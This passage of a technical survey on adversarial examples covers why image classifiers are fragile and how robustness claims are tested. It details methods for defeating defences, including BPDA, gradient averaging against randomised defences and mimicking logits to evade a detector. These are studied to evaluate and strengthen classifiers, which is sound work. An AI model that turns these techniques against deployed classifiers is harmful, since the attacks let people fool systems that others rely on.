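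Their data were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network learned from 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, then labelled 20 million new points without a mistake. The researchers attacked it with a version of PGD that kept every point on its own sphere, so the correct label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

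Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million, it is about 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance.

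Most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so most points are still close to an error. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances to errors were all close to the maximum that this geometry allows.

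The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the three designs, which suits spheres especially well, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When trained on only a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but its boundary was still wrong in more than half of the 500 directions.

Photographs and digits are not spread evenly over a sphere. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of possible errors that contains 1% of the digits, and the average L2 distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier about as accurate as this one to be about five times as robust.

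Later estimates for other image sets support this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found a large gap between the robustness that geometry allows and what the best classifiers of the time achieved. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) calculated that geometry would allow a robust accuracy above 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, although training might never find such a classifier. These calculations ignore which images belong to which class, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential for finding the true limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) considered how far apart the classes are and concluded that nothing in standard image tasks forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence*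 (2026) also doubts that the sphere result alone explains practical adversarial examples.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues instead that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network classifies as, say, a cat has far too many dimensions. On this account, removing adversarial examples would require reducing that number.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

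Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that much adversarial noise exploits real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number computed from an image x, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker adds the most harmful noise within the budget.

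Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 in either direction. The feature helps a network classify unaltered images, but an attack can change the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, so that the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps on unaltered images, even one that an attacker can easily reverse.

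To test whether the data play a role, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that it contained mainly robust features:

1. Train a network on PGD examples with an L2 budget of 0.5, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the robust network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same values as for the original image.
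4. Give the result the original image's label.
5. Train a new network in the ordinary way on these images alone, and test it on the unaltered test set.

Because the starting point is random, features that the robust network does not use are unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each new network labelled correctly.

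| Training images | Training method | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | On PGD examples | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the changed data thus produced a fairly robust network. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered its accuracy by no more than 2 points. However, building the new images required a network that had already been adversarially trained.

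The other construction tests whether fragile features are useful on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or always the next class on the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use 100 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network give the image the target label.
4. Store the altered image with the target label.
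5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers also ran the test with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images.

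| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most telling result is in the last row, where the network labeled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A network that learned only from what people can see would call cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong, so this one must have learned something about deer from the noise added to cats. When the researchers used a robust network to make the noise, the accuracy fell to 5.8%.

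Shared features would also explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by noise made for the ResNet-50 when they were trained normally.

### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the noise may also carry faint traces of robust features. With random targets, these could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the next-class version to rule this out, because its robust features point to the wrong label.

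Nakkiran (2019) produced adversarial noise that carries no useful feature in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10. At each step, his attack changed the image to push the attacked network towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the correct label. This should remove any feature that several networks share, leaving only noise that exploits faults specific to the attacked network.

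He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of noise. In the table, "transfer" is the share of images that a newly trained network also assigned the target label. The last two columns show how a network trained on the altered images performed on unaltered ones. This network scores well on true labels if it learned from the noise, and on shifted labels if it learned from the visible picture.

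| Noise | Success | Transfer | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's noise fooled the original network almost every time, but it rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on it learned nothing about the target class. Adversarial examples therefore don't require fragile features. Even with ordinary PGD, the network in the L∞ test learned more from the visible picture than from the noise.

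Nakkiran also constructed a task without any fragile features. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand L∞ noise of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, noise of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

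Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing faults such as overfitting would not make networks robust, because the fragile features would remain. They also noted that noise without useful features did not transfer, as their account predicts.

Researchers also criticized the definition of a feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that one can make a "fragile" feature by adding a useless fragile signal to a robust one, and Nakkiran considered the definition vacuous for similar reasons. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it was too loose, but replied that such mixtures could not have produced their results, because an attacker would flip only the useless part and a network trained on the images would learn the wrong labels. *Adversarial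 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for a stricter standard, under which a feature counts as useful only if it helps models trained in several different ways.

### Does the noise affect people?

If adversarial noise contains real information about the target class, people might respond to it too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) used noise that transfers strongly between networks and matched the networks' first processing stage to that of human vision. The noise influenced how people classified pictures they saw only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) also found that adversarial noise influences people.

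Both results fit the idea that some of the noise consists of patterns that both people and networks respond to. But influencing people's choices is a much weaker effect than fooling them. A network that correctly labels a picture of an elephant may confidently call the altered picture a clock, while a person would probably take the noise for a flaw in the image.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* examines whether people can work out which wrong label a machine gave an image. One experiment suggests they can when the images are altered handwritten digits. However, the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit, so the experiment is weak evidence about faint noise.

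### Too little data

A classifier may need far more examples to become robust than to become accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

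Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a more extreme case, in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. They also varied the amount of training data in experiments on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, and concluded that it was the main factor in robust performance.

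This explanation is compatible with fragile features, because a network that must ignore them can learn less from each image and so needs more images. Prach and Lampert themselves found directions of small variation that help an ordinary classifier but not a robust one. The two explanations differ, however, on the role of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues argue that in Schmidt's model, noise below the level at which robustness becomes impossible could not teach a new network about the target class, whereas the noise in their experiment did.

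### Features that share neurons

A network layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with others. Researchers call this superposition. Because of the overlaps, a change in one feature also slightly changes the values the network computes for others.

Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for each of 50 other features. If noise shifts each of those features by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the "dog" reading, that reading rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, although the "dog" feature itself hasn't changed. The small effects add up inside the network in the same way as in the linear explanation.

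*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested whether superposition makes very small networks vulnerable to adversarial noise. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only cautious claims about how much superposition matters in practice, since there are other explanations for adversarial vulnerability that don't involve it.

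Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may even be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In the much larger ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. That result is weaker evidence about the cause, because adversarial training changes many other things in a network.

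*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) controlled superposition by narrowing a layer, which forced the features to share fewer dimensions. It found that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It also suggests why an attack on one network can work on another. Correlations in the data influence how features overlap, so networks trained on similar data have similar overlaps.

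*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap between them. The features that networks dropped had indeed interfered more with others, on average, than those they kept.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they address different parts of the problem. The square-root rule compares adversarial noise with random noise, regardless of why the boundary is close to the images. Linearity describes how small changes add up, while fragile features could determine which changes are effective. Superposition could be how a network stores those features.

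The explanations differ mainly on whether a network without faults would still be vulnerable. If overfitting is the cause, as Tanay and Griffin suggested, better training should solve most of the problem. But if the cause is useful but fragile features, a network trained only for accuracy will keep using them however well it generalises.

Training a new network on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong classes that the first network gave them, helps to tell these causes apart. The new network learns to classify ordinary images correctly if the noise carries useful features, but not if the noise only exploits faults in the first network. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network learned the true classes, while Nakkiran created noise from which it did not, so both kinds of noise exist. Testing whether the noise also fools other networks provides similar evidence, because a fault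 peculiar to one network should not affect others.

Superposition and fragile features are harder to separate because adversarial training reduces both. A decisive test would change how much the features overlap in a large image classifier while keeping the features and training data the same. So far, researchers have controlled superposition directly only in small models.

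## When does surviving an attack show that a classifier is robust?

If an attack changes a label, anyone can run the altered image through the classifier and confirm the mistake. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the image may have no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, whereas its designers have to show that no attack can succeed.

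Random testing provides little evidence that a classifier is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker, however, searches for the failure directly. Without a mathematical proof, evidence of robustness therefore has to come from attacks that would probably have found an adversarial example if one existed.

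A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it specifies which attacks it covers. Carlini and colleagues ask the designers of a defence to state the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the maximum size of the noise. If the designers claim robustness to noise with an L2 length of up to 1.5, a successful attack with noise of length 2 does not refute the claim. The designers should assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, except secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the classifier. This exception covers random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

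### A defence that makes the gradient zero

Gradient masking is a common reason attacks fail on classifiers that are not robust. The earlier classifier, whose gradient rounded to zero after its logits grew 200-fold, is an example.

A defence can also produce a zero gradient by design. For example, the earlier linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and an image with a score of 1.0. If a new first step rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.05, both 0.51 and 0.52 become 0.50, so a tiny change to a pixel value usually has no effect on the score. The input gradient is then zero for every pixel value, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the label doesn't change.

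Yet the FGSM noise for the undefended classifier still works. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, the noise moves each value by 63% of the gap between levels. If the original values are spread evenly between levels, about 63% of them round to the next level, a jump of 0.05, and the rest round to the same level as before. The average change after rounding is still 0.0314, so the score falls by about 1.93, to −0.93, as it did without the defence. Someone who tested the defence with PGD would conclude that rounding had solved the problem.

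Athalye and colleagues developed a way around such steps, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the complete defended classifier, rounding included, but treats the rounding during backpropagation as if it did nothing. If r is the rounding step and f the classifier behind it, then r(x) is close to x, and

gradient of f(r(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point r(x).

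In the linear example, this recovers the weights, and FGSM needs only their signs. If the troublesome step changes the image a lot, the attacker instead uses the derivative of a smooth function that approximates the step.

The substitute belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely, presumably because they were then computing noise for a different classifier. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

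### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine papers reported white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences had what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the way the defence works. They distinguish three kinds:

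| Kind | Cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or unstable arithmetic | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or network, so that each gradient fits only one random draw | Averaging gradients over many draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop of computation before the final answer | Searching over new variables that make the loop unnecessary, or BPDA |

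The averaging method, expectation over transformation, had earlier produced the 3D-printed turtle. An attacker can average over a defence's random resizing of images in the same way as over a camera's movement.

The next table compares accuracy under the attacks in the original papers with accuracy under the new attacks, all at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

| Defence | Images | Original attacks | New attacks |
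|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues consider six of the seven defences completely broken and one, Defense-GAN, partly broken. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which held up with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of adversarial training whose designers had made only modest claims, which also held up.

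Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, but the resulting network was less robust than one trained adversarially without the encoding, which keeps about 50% accuracy at this budget. The attack they used in training could not handle the encoding well, so the network learned to resist only weak noise.

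Nine papers are a small sample, but expert reviewers had accepted all of them, and most had tested their defences against iterative attacks.

### Signs of a failed search

Masking often leaves traces in ordinary test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search is stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
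- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some labels correct.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more draws, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.

The second sign appeared in the paper on thermometer encoding. Noise transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%.

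These checks are easy to run in Foolbox, since a single call runs an attack at many budgets. But they catch only some failed searches, because a search can miss the best noise by a similar margin at every budget and still produce results that look orderly.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Carlini and colleagues argue that running even the best existing attacks with default settings is not a sufficient test, because researchers developed and tuned those attacks on older defences. They say the evaluator should work out why a particular defence might stop an attack and then design an adaptive attack, which avoids that obstacle.

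Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below its published figure. Accuracy did not always fall to zero, but most of the defences turned out to add no robustness at all. The designers of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the other did not reply.

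One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the output jumps. The designers reported an accuracy of 13.1% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 50.0% with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues tested it with Foolbox. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss close to an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient computed on one flat stretch gives no information about the next.

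They took 100 steps, each using the slope averaged over 20,000 copies of the image, with random noise about as large as the budget added to each copy. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training. The attack requires about two million evaluations per image, but an attack that needs this much computation still proves that the adversarial examples exist.

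Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and watching how the logits changed. PGD's images stood out because the network was unusually confident about them, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's images stood out because they lay so close to the boundary that a little noise changed the label. To avoid both signs, Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image from another class and searched for adversarial noise that reproduced that image's logits. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the images, compared with the 71.4% that its designers had reported. When the researchers also averaged over the detector's random noise, the detector caught none.

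The published results for a third defence, which combined three networks and a good deal of randomness, contained a clear warning sign, unlike those for that detector. Its designers had attacked it on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.5, and some labels had stayed correct. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could get more than about one digit in ten right if the attack worked. Because of its randomness, the defence also mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

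Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. That was a fair conclusion about fixed attack programs in 2020. They describe the work as reading a defence's paper and code, guessing why an attack fails, and running experiments to check. AI agents now do all of these things in other research, so the 2020 conclusion is weak evidence that breaking a defence still takes a human expert.

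### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results depend on who carries them out. For comparing many classifiers, researchers also need a test that everyone runs in the same way. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for this purpose. It has no settings for the user to adjust and combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
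3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The Square Attack is there for classifiers with masked gradients, because it uses none.

Auto-PGD differs from PGD mainly in how it sets the step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and stops at fixed checkpoints to decide whether to halve them. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size in either of two cases:

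- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

Between the checkpoints at 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. After each halving, the search returns to the best image so far. Seven halvings reduce the step to ε/64. The attack therefore explores widely at first and refines its best result later, and a longer run gives it more time for both. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new PGD step with 25% of the previous move.

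Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which differed in step size and momentum, on 43 classifiers trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. With the loss Croce and Hein proposed, it did so on 35 and lowered average robust accuracy to 48.53%, while the PGD version that was most often the best of the six lowered it to 50.47%. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on classifiers with masked gradients.

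The second attack on the list needs a targeted form of that loss. The untargeted form divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If an attacker's target happened to be the third-highest class, the two numbers would be equal and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the noise did. For a target t, the attack instead maximises

−(zᵧ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

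where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Like the untargeted form, it does not change if a defence multiplies all the logits by a constant.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and in nearly every case found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 classifiers, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence and say that it is not the strongest possible attack.

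*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the common standard by using it for a public ranking of defended classifiers. The ranking covers L2 and L∞ noise, each at a fixed budget, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls *RobustBench* the most widely used standard benchmark of robustness, but objects that it includes no ordinary classifiers for comparison.

A fixed test makes scores comparable, but it is the kind of non-adaptive test that Carlini and colleagues warn about. A defence may score well only because it stops these four attacks. A high score is most convincing when the defence uses a method that has already survived many adaptive attacks, such as adversarial training, and least convincing when it adds an unfamiliar step before or inside the network.

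### 102 implementations under one query limit

Even a standard attack can fail because of how it is coded. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attack implementations rather than classifiers. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks.

AttackBench gave each attack at most 2,000 queries per image. A prediction and a gradient each counted as one query, so an ordinary attack could take 1,000 steps. AttackBench wraps the network to count the queries. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful noise at any point in the run, because some implementations return only their last attempt.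 Fixed-budget attacks ran ten times per image with different values of ε, and the ten runs shared the 2,000 queries.

The score is based on robustness curves. Such a curve shows robust accuracy for every value of ε, starting at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falling as the budget grows. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. To estimate the lowest possible curve, Cinà and colleagues kept the smallest noise that any of the implementations had found for each image. An attack's optimality on a network is then

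(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*),

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the combined curve up to ε₀.

Suppose a network labels four images correctly, and the smallest known noises have lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The combined curve reaches zero at 0.4, and the area under it is the average length, 0.25. Another attack finds noises with lengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The 0.6 counts as 0.4 because the combined curve stops there, so the area is 0.275. Optimality is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or about 83%. A score of 100% would mean that the attack matched the smallest known noise on every image, though smaller noises may exist.

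Foolbox did well overall. Cinà and colleagues found that the top-ranked implementations often came from Foolbox, from a smaller library called AdvLib, or from the inventors' own code, but the results varied a lot from attack to attack. The table gives average optimality for L2 attacks over the five CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from the scores for each network.

| Attack | Foolbox version | Best other version |
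|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 88.3% | 22.6% |
| PGD | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 53.9% | 90.8% |
| DeepFool | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 30.9% | – |

The Fast Minimum-Norm result should concern anyone who uses Foolbox for L2 noise, because the same algorithm did far better in other code. Foolbox's L1 version matched the original code, and so did its L∞ version on the networks for which the paper gives both scores.

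The Brendel–Bethge score is a misleading measure of how good the algorithm is. On the undefended network, the attack averaged 634 predictions and no gradients per image, and its 5.4% success rate is about the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. It apparently never got past the search for a starting image. DeepFool used only about 80 gradients on that network because it stops as soon as the label changes. On another of the five networks, which uses k-Winners-Take-All, DeepFool almost completely failed, with an optimality of 0.9%.

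Foolbox's basic iterative method beat its PGD on all five networks. The two attacks are nearly the same, but the basic iterative method has larger default steps and no random start. Both options are easy to change, and an evaluator with a few hours to spare should try both settings.

Some code crashed, which at least alerts the user to a problem. Foolbox's L0 version of Fast Minimum-Norm crashed when it tried to access values outside an array. DeepFool in Torchattacks crashed on certain labels, and the original Brendel–Bethge code crashed if it failed to find a starting point for every image.

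One of the largest silent differences was in Auto-PGD with L1 noise on CIFAR-10, where the original code had an optimality of 90.9% and ART's version had 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original runs it once. The restarts shared 2,000 queries and used them up before the attack could try smaller noise budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib's version instead, but gives the same figure for ART.

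This result shows that two programs with the same name can support opposite conclusions about a classifier. It does not show that ART's attack is weak when the user can make more queries, since extra restarts then help. On ImageNet, a different default loss had a similar effect. The original Auto-PGD code used cross-entropy and scored 36.2% for L2 noise and 39.1% for L∞. AdvLib's version used the loss that Croce and Hein had designed to replace cross-entropy, and scored 95.9% and 97%.

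Nearly all of the best attacks use only the direction or signs of the gradient, and every first-ranked attack reduces its step size during the run. None of them reached 100% on average, so even the best attack misses noise that some other attack finds.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used this last observation to build an alternative to AutoAttack. They object that AutoAttack tests a classifier at only one budget, doesn't estimate how much smaller the noise could be, and requires as much computation for a rough answer as for a precise one. Their ensembles consist of minimum-norm attacks, so a single run gives the whole robustness curve.

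The pool contains seven attacks, including Fast Minimum-Norm, DDN, σ-zero and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. All can aim at a chosen wrong class, and five can also restart from random points. The program starts with an empty ensemble. At each stage, it gives more queries to the attack that would raise average optimality the most per added query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. An attack that finds its best noise quickly gets few queries. In the L1 ensembles, for instance, a run of Fast Minimum-Norm gets only 100.

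Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The table shows how often the 12,000-query ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on those 13, measured first by optimality over the whole curve and then by robust accuracy at AutoAttack's standard budget.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
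|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The comparison over the whole curve favours the ensembles, because the researchers measured optimality against the best known noise, which came from the same pool of attacks, and had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from tests at about ten budgets. AutoAttack was designed for tests at one budget, so that comparison favours it. The differences there are small, except for a few ImageNet classifiers under L2 noise, one of which fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the ensemble. For L∞ noise, the most common test, AutoAttack's results from 2020 onwards therefore look close to what today's best gradient attacks can achieve.

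Unlike AutoAttack, the ensembles contain only attacks that rely on gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, they can't properly test a defence that masks gradients. An evaluator of an unfamiliar defence should add the Square Attack or another attack that uses only the classifier's outputs.

The stronger argument against testing at a single budget is that the choice of budget can change how classifiers rank. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten different L2 budgets, 17 of them moved by five places or more. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places as the L∞ budget varied. Some movement is inevitable, since the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy at tiny budgets, and hardly any images are still classified correctly at huge ones. But some pairs of classifiers also swap places at budgets as reasonable as the standard one.

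Evaluators can sometimes reject a new defence after only a quick test. More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so if a quick test of the new defence already gives a lower curve than a thorough test of an established one, further attacks on the new defence can't close the gap. Scionis and colleagues show a case in which 4,000 queries were enough to reject a candidate. The rejection is still provisional, because someone may later find a better attack on the established defence.

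### Reading two curves that cross

Testing at a single budget can miss information about a classifier's robustness, as two of the CIFAR-10 networks in the same study show. Network A was trained on L∞ noise and network B on a mixture of L1, L2 and L∞ noise. Both were tested against L2 noise from the 12,000-query ensemble.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 70.3% | 58.9% |
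| Area under the curve, as a share of the best possible with all 20 networks | 59.5% | 60.4% |

At the standard budget of 0.5, network A still labels 703 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 589 for network B.

The curves cross at a larger budget, and beyond that point network B keeps more of its labels. The area under a robustness curve equals the average length of the smallest noise that fools the network, if images it already mislabels count as zero. Rauber and colleagues used this average as their definition of robustness when they built Foolbox. By this measure B is ahead, but only by about 1.5% (60.4 versus 59.5). Network A withstands moderate noise on more images than B does, but B can withstand much larger noise on some images.

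Which network is more robust therefore depends on the noise the user expects. For noise of length 0.5 or less, the evidence for A at the standard budget is strong. AutoAttack gave almost the same figures, 71.1% for A and 58.9% for B, and the gap of 11 points is several times the sampling error for 1,000 images. A new attack would reverse the order only if it changed the labels of more than 110 further images on A and no further images on B. The order by area is much less certain, since a slightly better attack or another sample of images could reverse it.

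## How resistant can image classifiers be made?

Adversarial training has withstood attacks designed to break it better than any other practical defence. It has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to nearly 74% at the usual L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. However, it makes training take much longer and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

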